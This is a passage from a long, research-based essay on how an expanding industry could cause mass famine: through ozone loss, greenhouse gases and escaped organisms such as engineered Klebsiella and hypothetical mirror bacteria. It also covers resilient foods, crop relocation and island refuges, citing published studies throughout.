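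Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA (2009) simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, the pace of an ordinary economy. By 2065, production had grown about twelvefold from 1980, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone.

It is much less clear how badly this would have hurt harvests. *A meta-analysis of plant field studies simulating stratospheric ozone depletion* (Searles, Flint and Caldwell, 2001) found only modest reductions in plant growth under the extra ultraviolet light from ozone losses of 10–20%. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that by the end of the century damaged plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon, adding 0.5 to 1 °C of warming. Farmers can't shield 700 million hectares of grain from ultraviolet light. There are few field data for ozone losses above 20%, and a famine is plausible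 but unproven.

Ground-level ozone is a pollutant that forms when nitrogen oxides from engines and power stations react in sunlight with methane or other organic gases. It enters leaves through the same pores as carbon dioxide, damages the tissue inside and makes crops age early. In *Closing the global ozone yield gap* (2018), Gina Mills and colleagues estimated that ozone reduced yields in 2010–12 by 12% for soybeans, 7% for wheat, 6% for maize and 4% for rice, a total of 227 million tonnes a year. This is more than the world loses in most bad harvests, but people don't notice a shortage because the loss happens every year.

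If the damage grew in proportion to emissions, about three more doublings of emissions would cut food production roughly in half. This is probably too pessimistic, because ozone doesn't rise in proportion to emissions. Very high levels of nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and emissions from cities and power stations often lower it nearby while raising it downwind. Farmers could also choose crop varieties that tolerate ozone better.

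### Long-lived industrial greenhouse gases

Some gases used in refrigeration, electronics and electrical equipment trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide. They absorb heat at wavelengths that other gases let through to space, and some of them last for thousands of years. They make up only about 2% of today's greenhouse emissions, measured by their warming effect, and a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol restricts one large group of them. The atmosphere's size offers little protection, since a small mass of these gases is enough to change the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation judged that ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction but that deliberate warming with much stronger gases could. If the warming were instead a side effect of growing industry, the danger would depend on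 whether that industry found these gases useful and whether it stopped leaks.

### Which change would come first

The table ranks the routes by how many times the relevant emissions would have to double before each route might kill most people. Most entries are rough calculations from the figures above.

| Route | Growth needed | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, long-lived greenhouse gases | Little by weight, but industry would have to use and leak much more of them | Physics well understood; future use unknown |
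| Warming from carbon dioxide | 3 to 4 doublings at 3% a year, or about 8 if emissions double yearly; either would use most of the known fuel | High for the gas, moderate for the warming, low for deaths |
| Ground-level ozone | At least 3 doublings | Low, because the chemistry may limit it |
| Loss of the ozone layer | Nearly 4 doublings from 1980 production | High for the ozone, low for harvests |
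| Sulphate haze in the lower air | More than 4 doublings | Low |
| Fine particles | 7 doublings or more | Very low |
| Carbon dioxide as a poison | More carbon than known fuels contain | High |
| Lack of oxygen | Out of reach even if all fuel, plants and soils burned | Very high |

Industry also warms the planet directly by releasing heat, but today's energy use would have to double nearly seven times before that heat caused as much warming as a doubling of carbon dioxide.

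The upper half of the table overlaps with the three to five doublings of energy use after which solar panels could take over farmland, so several kinds of damage could arrive together. If ozone cut a harvest by a quarter and heat cut the remainder by a quarter, the harvest would be down by 44%. Most of this could happen while industry covered no more than a few per cent of the planet, which fits the premise that damage comes early.

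Some pollution would also harm the industry that caused it. Haze and soot would dim its solar panels, acid would corrode its metal, and dust would ruin its chips. Its operators would therefore have reason to control these pollutants even if they cared nothing for people. They would have less reason to limit carbon dioxide or protect the ozone layer, since machines don't need crops and can be shielded from ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide and ozone-destroying chemicals also stay in the air longest, so stopping the industry would not quickly undo the harm.

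## Released organisms that could damage crops and ecosystems

A living thing can spread from a few cells, whereas polluting the whole atmosphere takes billions of tonnes of material. An organism made for industry, such as a microbe that digests crop waste or frees metal from ore, could escape and accidentally harm crops, soils or animals. Biological weapons are a separate subject because their danger depends on what an attacker wants.

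### Growth from a small start

If a factory releases twice as much of a gas, its concentration roughly doubles. The number of organisms some time after an escape depends much more on how fast they breed and die:

N = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

Here N₀ is the number released, b and d are the births and deaths per organism per day, and t is the number of days. The population grows if b is larger than d and dies out if d is larger, regardless of how many organisms were released. The formula describes only the early stage, before food or space runs short.

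A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so a one-gram spill contains about a trillion cells, roughly the number one cell produces after 40 doublings. If the population doubled every day, the descendants of a single escaped cell would reach any given population only about 40 days later than those of the one-gram spill.

The size of a release matters when it is very small, because a few cells can die out by chance. In the simplest model, n cells and all their descendants die out with probability (d/b)ⁿ, where b is the birth rate and d is the death rate. If b is 10% higher than d, one cell has a 9% chance of founding a lasting population, and a hundred cells have a 99.99% chance.

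A larger industry would also have more accidents. Suppose 1,000 factories used a hardy organism, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an escape that took hold. The chance of at least one such escape in a given year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The harm from an escape wouldn't depend on the size of the industry, so it could come early in an expansion, when industry covered almost none of the planet, or without any runaway expansion.

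### Why most engineered organisms die out

An engineered microbe usually spends energy on a trait that is useful to people but not to the microbe. Microbes without that burden outgrow it in the wild, including mutants of its own strain that have lost the added gene. Laboratory strains have also been grown for generations in warmth, with rich food and no predators, so they are often poorly suited to life outside.

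In the best field test, Michael Crawley and colleagues planted engineered oilseed rape, potatoes, maize and sugar beet beside ordinary versions in twelve British habitats and followed them for ten years. They reported in *Transgenic crops in natural habitats* (2001) that the engineered plants were never more invasive or persistent than the ordinary ones. Nearly all plants of both kinds died out within four years, because crops compete badly with wild vegetation.

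Hardier organisms can persist after they escape. A lawn grass that companies engineered to survive a weedkiller escaped from field trials in Oregon and Idaho in the 2000s, and it still grows along ditches there. Its added gene helps it only where people spray that weedkiller, and it has not taken over the surrounding land. New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification (2001) concluded that the risk of escape depends on the organism and its use, and contrasted a weakened bacterium in a laboratory with a crop that sheds fertile pollen. An organism made to work outdoors would be more dangerous than most, because its makers would have bred it to survive there.

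### Diseases that reached new hosts

Natural diseases that people carried to new places show how much harm an escaped organism can do. Potato blight, caused by a fungus-like microbe from the Americas, spread across much of western Europe in the summer of 1845. By common estimates, Belgium lost 87% of its potatoes that year, and Ireland lost about 30% in 1845 and 88% in 1846. Around a million of Ireland's 8.5 million people, or 12%, died in the famine, compared with about 1% of Belgians. About three million Irish people had lived almost entirely on potatoes, while Belgians ate more grain and had more ways to earn money. Farmers had no effective treatment for blight until the 1880s.

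Chestnut blight, a fungus from Asia, was killing trees in New York by 1904. Within about fifty years it had killed some four billion American chestnuts from Maine to Mississippi. Attempts to stop it failed. But oaks and other trees replaced the chestnuts, because the fungus did little harm to most of them.

Rinderpest, a cattle virus, reached the Horn of Africa in 1887, probably with imported animals. It killed around 90% of Ethiopia's cattle, and farmers couldn't plough without oxen. Drought and locusts worsened the famine that followed, and by some estimates a third of Ethiopians died. That is the largest share of a country's people lost in any of these cases, though the population figures are guesses.

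Bananas are the clearest recent example of a genetically uniform crop hit by disease. Cavendish bananas, which are clones of one another, make up about half of the world's harvest and nearly all exports. A soil fungus called Tropical Race 4 kills the plants and can survive in soil for decades, and no fungicide cures it. It had spread from Southeast Asia to Africa by 2013 and to Colombia by 2019. World banana production has kept growing because the fungus moves slowly and growers can plant elsewhere.

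Uniform staple crops are also vulnerable to disease. In 1970 about 85% of American maize shared a trait that made it susceptible to a leaf fungus, and the country lost 15% of its crop. Seed companies brought back resistant maize within about two years.

A microbe that thrives on one plant rarely attacks many unrelated crops severely, because its adaptations to that plant's defences usually work poorly on others. Serge Savary and colleagues (2019) estimated that all pests and diseases together already reduce the world's wheat harvest by 22% and its rice harvest by 30%. For disease to halve today's wheat harvest, the loss would have to rise from 22% to about 61%. To halve the world's food, losses of other crops would have to rise similarly at the same time.

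### The bacterium that was supposed to kill every plant

In the 1980s researchers engineered a soil bacterium, *Klebsiella planticola*, to make alcohol from crop residues so that farmers wouldn't have to burn them. The leftover sludge could have served as fertilizer. Holmes, Ingham and colleagues added the bacterium to small containers of sandy soil with wheat (*Effects of Klebsiella planticola SDF20 on soil biota and wheat growth*, 1999). The wheat died, but wheat grown in soil with the parent strain, which lacked the added gene, survived.

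In February 2001 Elaine Ingham, one of the researchers, testified for the Green Party before New Zealand's Royal Commission. She argued that releasing the engineered strain would lead to "the death of all terrestrial plants", because bacteria spread worldwide, the parent species lives on the roots of every plant anyone has checked, and the engineered strain makes more than enough alcohol to kill any plant (Ingham 2001, *Dr. Elaine Ingham's Testimony (Executive Summary)*). She added that US regulators had already approved field trials.

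Walter, Berridge and Tribe, in *Evidence in Rebuttal*, checked these claims for the Life Sciences Network, a group of companies and scientists that supported genetic engineering. The paper Ingham had cited didn't exist, and American regulators had no record of approving a trial. Ingham said the reference was an error and substituted the 1999 paper, which she said fully supported her conclusions. *The Agribusiness Examiner*, a newsletter that had run the story, tried to apologise for possibly misleading its readers.

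The strongest evidence against the claim came from the experiment itself. The number of engineered bacteria fell about a million-fold in eight weeks, halving roughly every three days, so the bacterium was dying out even in the soil where it had killed wheat. The researchers had also started with 100 million bacteria per gram of soil, far more than an accidental release would add. The alcohol in the soil was several hundred times too dilute to harm plants, and natural strains of the species also make alcohol.

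Walter and colleagues went too far in suggesting that the number of added bacteria alone might have killed the wheat, because the parent strain, added in the same number, didn't kill it. The added gene probably had some effect, even if alcohol wasn't the cause.

The extrapolation failed because a species that lives everywhere may consist of many strains suited to different places, and the experiment provided no evidence that this strain could spread. Killing plants in pots shows that an organism can harm them at a certain dose, but to threaten the world's crops, it must also multiply outdoors and keep its harmful trait while competing with other soil organisms.

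### Mirror bacteria

The most serious current warning is about mirror bacteria, which don't exist but which scientists might eventually build. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Ordinary evolution couldn't produce one, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

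Early interest in mirror life was partly industrial. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how George Church and Ed Regis's book *Regenesis* presented it as a separate biology that couldn't interact with the rest of nature. Viruses that ruin ordinary industrial cultures wouldn't infect it.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that this resistance could make an escape disastrous. Viruses and many microscopic predators that kill ordinary bacteria depend on molecules with the usual handedness, so they might not be able to kill mirror bacteria. The immune systems of people, animals and plants also detect many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria. Several of the 38 scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had doubted at first that the danger was large. The group couldn't rule out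 "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", and concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they are safe.

Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, write that a mirror bacterium would probably grow slowly, because much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the population might still increase if far fewer of the bacteria died. Cooper and Sweere compare the likely weakness of human immunity to mirror bacteria with two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune system and kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Some existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria in a patient, but nobody could treat all the world's soil and water.

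Several considerations make the outcome less certain:

- The shortage of usable food might keep births below deaths in most places. If so, the bacteria would die out like the engineered *Klebsiella*.
- Mirror bacteria would probably lack working versions of the tools that ordinary pathogens use to attach to cells and invade them. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article, British government science advisers have made a similar point. Cooper and Sweere reply that bacteria often get in through small wounds and leaks in the gut.
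- Some immune defences don't depend on handedness. If they can work alone, they might contain an infection. If they need a signal from a part of the immune system that mirror molecules don't trigger, they might hardly work at all.
- Adamala and colleagues say that scientists have studied plant immunity less than human immunity, so the case for lost harvests is weaker than the case for human disease.

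The warnings are also less independent than they look. Cooper signed the 2024 article, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which promotes discussion of the risks. According to *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, the debate has focused on dangers. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that speakers at meetings in Japan described possible benefits for drugs and materials. Adamala and colleagues answer that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making a living cell.

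Like the *Klebsiella* argument, the mirror argument relies on extrapolation, since nobody has watched a mirror bacterium grow. But its supporters have published their reasoning in detail and asked for criticism, and researchers can test parts of it safely. Cooper and Sweere suggest studying how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, which should indicate how well mirror bacteria would grow on ordinary ones. Evidence that mirror bacteria would starve in most soils would greatly weaken the warning.

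### What scientists and governments have done

John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea, a remark Ireland (2026) repeats in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what research should be allowed, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. In 2026, according to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, and another conference took place in Singapore in September.

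Turning this agreement into rules has been slower. In 2024 Adamala and colleagues asked funders to declare they wouldn't support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria. This autumn, kz24.news reports, *The Economist* was still urging countries to agree not to fund such work, and to monitor orders of unusual biological components. In July researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. Much ordinary work on proteins and synthetic cells is useful, and scientists don't want to ban it.

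There is probably time to write such rules. In RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) says scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years. AI could shorten this by speeding up biological research, and *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, reports that progress in AI is already bringing mirror life closer.

### What it would take to kill most people

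For an escaped organism to kill most people through hunger alone, all of the following would have to be true:

1. It multiplies outdoors without human help, in most climates where people farm.
2. It destroys several unrelated crops, or attacks something they all need, such as the microbes that keep soil fertile.
3. It spreads worldwide within a few years, before farmers can change crops and breeders can find resistant varieties.
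4. No affordable treatment works on hundreds of millions of hectares.

Losing one crop wouldn't kill most people. Cereals together supply somewhat over half of people's calories, directly or through animals. Losing all of them could kill most people if countries stopped trading food, but probably wouldn't if countries shared it well. Farmers could plant potatoes, cassava and beans on the empty fields within a few seasons. A disease that killed only livestock would leave more grain for people, although farmers who plough with oxen could still starve, as they did in Ethiopia.

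Potato blight spread quickly but infected few plant species. Every attempt to control chestnut blight failed, but the disease took decades and did little harm to most other trees. Many separate outbreaks could together cause damage that one disease couldn't, but they would have to occur within a few years of each other. That is unlikely unless an industry were releasing hardy organisms in great numbers.

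Mirror bacteria are the main published candidate for meeting all four conditions. They might also kill people directly by infection, including people with enough food and perhaps those in remote refuges. Whether they could kill most people depends mainly on whether they could grow in ordinary soil, water and bodies, which is unknown. There is too little evidence to estimate the probability usefully. It is high enough to justify not making them, but too uncertain to support a prediction that industry would kill most people this way.

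## Resilient foods and adaptation

In a severe loss of sunlight, hungry people would change their crops, slaughter their animals and eat things they now ignore. Most famine estimates instead assume that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places. If adaptation replaced enough of the lost food, the premise that the food gap stays open would be false.

The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce launched research on this possibility with their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. Storing enough food for years without proper harvests would be extremely expensive, so they looked for foods that need little or no sunlight. *Alternative Foods as a Solution to Global Food Supply Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce, 2016) proposed growing mushrooms on trees and feeding natural gas to bacteria. Denkenberger also co-founded ALLFED, which has since done most of the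 research. ALLFED claims in *What are resilient foods?* that everyone on Earth could still have enough to eat after a global catastrophe, but only if people develop the foods and systems beforehand.

*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) sets three tests for a resilient food. It must be able to feed a significant share of humanity, its production must stay high while resources are scarce, and it must scale up before stored food runs out. Mushrooms now look unsuitable as a staple because the world's 2021 crop would have met only about 0.2% of people's calorie needs, and they take a lot of money and energy per calorie to produce.

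### Eating what animals eat

The quickest measure is to use crops only to feed people, which needs no new technology. Livestock eat about 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% goes to biofuels and other uses. Chickens need about 8 calories of feed to produce one calorie of meat, and cattle need more than 30. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that growing crops only for people would raise the available calories by about 70%, enough for another 4 billion people.

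Diverting animal feed to people helps less when harvests fail, because feed crops fail too. If the harvest fell by 90%, diverting all the feed would give people 70% more food, but the total would still be very small.

Farmers also couldn't slaughter all their animals at once, since slaughterhouses could probably work only about 10% faster than they do now. It would be easier to stop breeding and let the herds shrink. Some cattle would be worth keeping, because they can turn grass and straw into milk. By one estimate, this milk could supply 8.5% of the world's calorie needs, though it's unclear how well modern dairy cows would do on a diet of straw.

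### Farming in the cold

Crop relocation means growing cold-tolerant crops in places that used to be warm. Potatoes and rapeseed can withstand temperatures just above freezing, and wheat, barley and sugar beet can survive some frost. In a severe nuclear winter, much of the tropics would probably stay frost-free during the growing season, so farmers there could replace some of their maize and rice with these crops.

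*Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge et al., 2024) assumes that crop relocation takes two months to begin and another eight to affect harvests, and estimates that it would raise yields in the coldest year from 11% to 17% of normal. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers et al., 2025) finds that relocation could help more, roughly doubling food production in the worst years. Without relocation, the estimated fall in calories is 23% with 16 Tg of soot, 53% with 47 Tg and 85% with 150 Tg. The two studies share several researchers and use the same crop model, Mink, so their agreement that relocation helps a great deal is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

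In the first physical test, *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), researchers grew wheat, canola (a kind of rapeseed) and potatoes in chambers with the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. Under tropical conditions, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of today's world average. Canola and potatoes also grew well, though the researchers had only one pot of each. Under temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers recovered some grain by hand, but a combine harvester would have recovered much less. Crop models don't include this kind of failure, so they may overestimate how much wheat temperate countries could grow.

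Seed is another obstacle. *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe* (McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that many traditional varieties, which farmers have bred for local conditions, would be poorly suited to the new climate. Switching to faster-ripening maize would raise production by only about 10% over the recovery period, according to *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*. The researchers proposed preparing "agricultural resilience kits" of fast-growing, cold-adapted seed, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk. Tropical farmers would also have to learn unfamiliar methods. *A Transfer of Agricultural Practices from North to Equatorial Regions* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2025) suggests that they could borrow simple frost protection techniques from the north.

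Greenhouses could offset part of the cold. The cheapest are plastic sheeting over a wooden frame. Rivers and colleagues estimate that where the tropics cooled by 12.5 °C, the air inside would be only 9 °C cooler than normal, and crops would yield about 44% more than outdoors. They model greenhouses on 190 million hectares, about 150 times the area of food greenhouses in 2019. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that greenhouses could meet around 30% of the world's food needs after the first year, but factories might not be able to make enough plastic sheeting. The sheeting also blocks some of the little light that remains.

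People could also farm more land. The same review cites an estimate that the world could double its cropland in less than a year, largely by clearing young forest on gentle slopes. The supply of forestry and construction machinery would probably limit this, especially in the tropical countries where the new land would be most useful. Rivers and colleagues leave this measure out of their model, so the potential may be larger than they found.

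### Seaweed

Seaweed tolerates cold water and weak light. Farmers tie pieces of it to long ropes held up by buoys, harvest most of the growth and leave the rest to regrow. Substantial production might be possible within six months, according to *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*. García Martínez and colleagues cite a model in which seaweed supplies the equivalent of 45% of global calorie demand in less than a year.

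People couldn't eat that much seaweed. It contains a lot of iodine, and many people digest it poorly, so Rivers and colleagues limit it to 10% of each person's calories. Animals could eat some of the rest.

Even 10% would take a huge industrial effort. Rivers and colleagues calculate that it would require 2,100 square kilometres of new seaweed farms a day, using about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope. They estimate that the world made 223.5 tonnes of this rope a day in 2016, about 1/300 of that amount. The world makes enough plastic for the rope, but it would need many more machines to twist it. The seaweed would also have to be dried in cold, humid weather.

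### Food from factories

Wood is largely cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people can't digest. Paper mills already separate cellulose from the rest of the wood. To make food, they would add enzymes that cut the chains into sugar, then purify and concentrate the syrup. Rivers and colleagues assume that work on converting two-thirds of the world's paper mills could begin after two months. Sugar would be available sooner than most factory foods, but it provides only energy, so people would need protein and vitamins from elsewhere.

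Some bacteria can live on the methane in natural gas. García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Methane Single Cell Protein*, describe how a factory could turn them into food:

1. It feeds methane, oxygen, ammonia and minerals into a tank of water that contains the bacteria.
2. The bacteria multiply until they make up 1–3% of the liquid's weight.
3. Machines remove most of the water.
4. Heat or another treatment removes much of the genetic material, which in large amounts can cause gout and kidney stones.
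5. A dryer turns what is left into a powder that is roughly two-thirds protein.

Companies already make this protein, mainly for animal feed. A plant that makes about 100,000 tonnes a year, enough to meet the full energy needs of nearly 700,000 people, would normally take 87 weeks to build. Crews working around the clock might finish in 27 weeks, but the cost would rise from $329 million to $481 million.

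If the chemical, power, paper and similar industries spent their whole construction budget of $489 billion a year on plants that make protein from natural gas, they could supply about 2% of the world's calories and 7–11% of its protein after one year, and all the protein people need in 2.5 to 4.5 years. This would take up to a quarter of the world's natural gas and about a quarter of its ammonia. Some of that ammonia would be available because farmers would have fewer crops to fertilize.

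The powder would cost an estimated $3 to $5 per kilogram in shops. A day's calories from it would cost $1.20 to $2.00, around half the income of someone living on $3 a day. Nobody could live on the powder alone, but at such prices many people might starve even if factories made enough food.

### How many people the measures could feed

Rivers and colleagues modelled monthly food production for ten years after a war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. If countries stop trading food, the model calculates how many people each country could feed from its own supplies. If trade continues, it treats the world as one country. The results are the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing.

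With no trade and no adaptation, the share is 15%. The table shows how it rises as people add measures, with each row including the measures above it.

| Measures | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Waste less food, end biofuels after 6 months and animal feed after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| Save stores for the coldest years and feed people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Add cool-tolerant crops, greenhouses, seaweed, wood sugar and gas protein | 68% | 109% |

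These results are far more hopeful than Xia and colleagues' estimate that ideal sharing would feed only about a third of humanity in the second year. Much of the difference probably comes from stored food, which Xia and colleagues assume people would eat in the first year.

On these figures, most people could survive even the worst case without new foods, as long as countries either traded or rationed strictly, but the majority could be as small as 51%. Rivers and colleagues consider their results an upper limit on survival. They leave out the direct effects of war, economic collapse, and the loss of trade in fertilizer and seed. They also assume that governments or donors have spent $30 million to $300 million preparing the new foods beforehand.

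Without trade, the new foods raise the share of people fed by 17 percentage points. With trade, they feed the 31% of people who would otherwise go unfed and leave a surplus of about 9% of the world's needs. Tropical countries gain most from seaweed, greenhouses and relocated crops, while cold industrial countries depend more on sugar and gas protein. Without trade, neither group can send its surplus to the other. Some countries would also run out of food before the new sources were ready. Nigeria, for example, has small stores and a late growing season, so the new foods would save few people there.

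Continued trade is doubtful, because countries have banned exports before and Jehn and colleagues' model projects heavy import losses. Rivers and colleagues suggest that new foods could encourage trade, because countries with more to eat are more willing to export. This is plausible for coastal countries with more seaweed than their people can eat, but nobody has tested it.

### The gap months

New foods take months to arrive, so survival could depend on how long stored food lasts. Suppose the sky darkens when the world's grain stores are near their yearly low, with enough to feed everyone for about 6.5 months. In the coldest year, farms would produce 11% of their normal output if crops weren't relocated. Today's crops contain about 1.9 times the calories people need, even after waste, so that harvest would meet about 20% of people's needs (0.11 × 1.9) if none of it were fed to animals.

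If everyone ate a full ration from the start, the stores would shrink as follows:

1. For six months, stores would cover the remaining 80% of needs. This would use up 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 months of food and leave 1.7.
2. Seaweed would then add 10%, so stores would have to cover 70%. They would last another 1.7 / 0.7 = 2.4 months and run out about 8.4 months after the start.
3. The first relocated crops would arrive after ten months and raise the farms' share to about a third.

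For nearly seven weeks there would be food for only 30% of people. Many of the rest would die before the new harvest.

Rationing could close this gap. Over the ten months, stores, farms and seaweed would provide 6.5 + 2 + 0.4 = 8.9 months of food for everyone. If governments started rationing immediately, each person could have 89% of a full ration, or about 1,870 kilocalories a day. Cubans ate about that much in 1993 and lost weight, but they didn't starve in large numbers.

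After ten months, food stocks would be gone, and farms and seaweed would cover only about 43% of food needs. Greenhouses, milk, sugar and protein from gas-fed microbes would have to provide much of the rest almost at once. The microbial protein would cover only about 2% of calories by the end of the first year.

Rivers and colleagues start with larger stores, enough for 12 months in May. They count sugar, oilseeds and vegetable oil as well as grain, and estimate each country's stores for that month. At full rations, these stores would last nearly 18 months, giving the new foods almost eight more months to scale up. The size of the stores and the speed of rationing therefore matter as much as any new technology.

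### Without industry, or without control of it

Most of these measures depend on people having factories, energy and some control over land. The table gives a rough judgement of which would still work, based on what each one requires.

| Measure | After an infrastructure loss | If people lose control of land and factories |
|---|---|---|
| Eating animal feed and livestock | Works near farms, though farmers need oxen for ploughing | Works only for grain and animals that people still hold |
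| Cool-tolerant crops | Limited by lack of transport for seed | Mostly fails |
| Greenhouses | Limited to plastic sheeting already made | Mostly fails |
| Seaweed | Small farms only | Possible on coasts that industry leaves alone |
| Sugar from wood | Fails | Fails |
| Protein from natural gas | Fails | Fails |

After an infrastructure loss, production of the two factory foods would stop when the power did, and harvests would be much smaller without fertilizer and fuel. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest seaweed and leaf protein for this case. Communities can make leaf protein with simple equipment by crushing leaves, pressing out the juice and heating it until the protein separates. But the work is slow, the product tastes bitter and grassy, and some leaves are toxic. Moersdorf and colleagues' yield estimates assume that people could make and distribute enough hand tools and ploughs, and would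 be too high otherwise.

Losing sunlight and industry together would be far worse. Rivers and colleagues' model doesn't cover that combination, and most of the measures that raise their result from 15% to 68% would then be unavailable or much less effective.

People could also lose control of factories that still worked. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, machines own most of the economy and people can't afford food. Paper mills could still make sugar, and gas plants could still make protein, but their owners would have no reason to unless somebody paid or forced them. An expanding industry would also compete for the engineers, steel and electricity needed to build food plants. If that industry doubled every year, it would grow 6- to 23-fold in the 2.5 to 4.5 years needed to replace the world's protein.

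### Disruptions that don't end

A nuclear winter eventually ends, and much of the adaptation plan relies on this because people can use up their stores and slaughter most of their animals only once. A year's worth of stored food would meet 20% of needs each year for five years. If the bad years never ended, people would have to live entirely on the food they could keep producing.

Some measures could still work in a lasting disruption. If the climate settled into a colder but stable state, farmers would have time to find suitable crops, and factories could keep making food long after stored food ran out. A disruption that kept growing would be much harder to handle, because relocated crops could fail as the tropics cooled further, or industry could take new farmland soon after people had cleared it.

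Protein powder made from gas needs very little land, so it is the best test of how much an industrial expansion would have to take from people to starve them. Each kilogram takes 31 to 42.5 kilowatt-hours of energy to make, including the gas itself. Producing everyone's calories this way would take about 4 to 6 terawatts, between a fifth and a third of the energy the world uses today. People would still need other foods for a complete diet, so this measures only the energy involved.

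By the time an industry used eight times as much energy as today, solar panels might cover half the world's cropland. The industry could replace the lost calories with the same 4 to 6 terawatts, which would be only 3 or 4% of its supply. Without access to that energy, most people would have only the food they could grow, catch or gather on the land and coasts they still held.

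## Islands, bunkers and how few survivors are enough

Farming would probably not fail everywhere at once, so some people might survive a famine that killed nearly everyone else. For humanity to continue, some people would first have to survive the early years, which would depend on whether the places they lived had enough food, warmth and air. Their descendants would then have to last for generations, which would depend on their numbers, their luck and whether conditions improved.

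### Islands that could feed themselves

Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, looked in 2022 for the island nations most likely to survive a sunlight reduction with their institutions and technology intact. Southern islands should do better than most places, because the sea around them cools slowly and all the nuclear-armed states are in the Northern Hemisphere. For each of 38 island nations, they took the calories its farms produce per person and subtracted the losses that nuclear winter modellers had calculated. With 150 Tg of soot in the atmosphere, five nations would still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day.

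| | Production in 2013 (kcal per person per day) | With 150 Tg of soot | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

These figures come from a preprint, and peer review changed some of them slightly but left the same five nations. Those nations could together feed about 120 million people, or 1.5% of humanity, so most people could die in the worst nuclear winter while a population larger than Germany's still had enough to eat.

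Being an island isn't enough. Only eight of the 38 nations passed the test with 5 Tg of soot, which hardly reduces harvests, so most of the others must already produce too little food for their own people.

Boyd and Wilson then compared the nations on 13 factors, including food, energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, political stability and military spending. Australia had the best average rank, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The method gives internet use as much weight as food, and ranks don't show how large the differences are. For example, Australia could feed about twenty times as many extra people as New Zealand. An earlier ranking for pandemics, in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, had the same top three.

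King and Jones (2021), in *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of 'Nodes of Persisting Complexity'*, considered a different disaster, in which climate change and other pressures cause world trade and industry to break down. They took the 20 countries that did best on a University of Notre Dame index of vulnerability to climate change and scored each from 1 to 5 on farmland per person, on distance from large populations, and on its own energy and manufacturing. New Zealand and Australia got 13 points out of 15, Ireland 12, and Iceland and the United Kingdom 11.

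King and Jones then divided each country's total by its rank on the index. New Zealand, ranked second, scored 6.5, and Australia, ranked thirteenth, scored 1.0. New Zealand's lead comes entirely from dividing by rank, so it is weak evidence that New Zealand would be a better refuge than Australia. Britain and Ireland would be poor choices in a nuclear winter, because northern countries would cool most.

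Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on how different regions would cope with nuclear war, eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and the loss of infrastructure. They found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, but even it would need trade. The review isn't independent of the earlier rankings, since Boyd is one of its authors and it partly counts how often other researchers name each country. It also identifies a conflict that affects every candidate: remote islands are easy to isolate but rarely have much industry.

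### New Zealand without ships

New Zealand normally exports about 8,150 kilocalories of food a day for each of its residents. Boyd and Wilson estimate that a severe nuclear winter would reduce this to about 3,400, well above what a person needs. Most of this food is milk, and the exported milk powder alone could meet about 90% of the country's needs.

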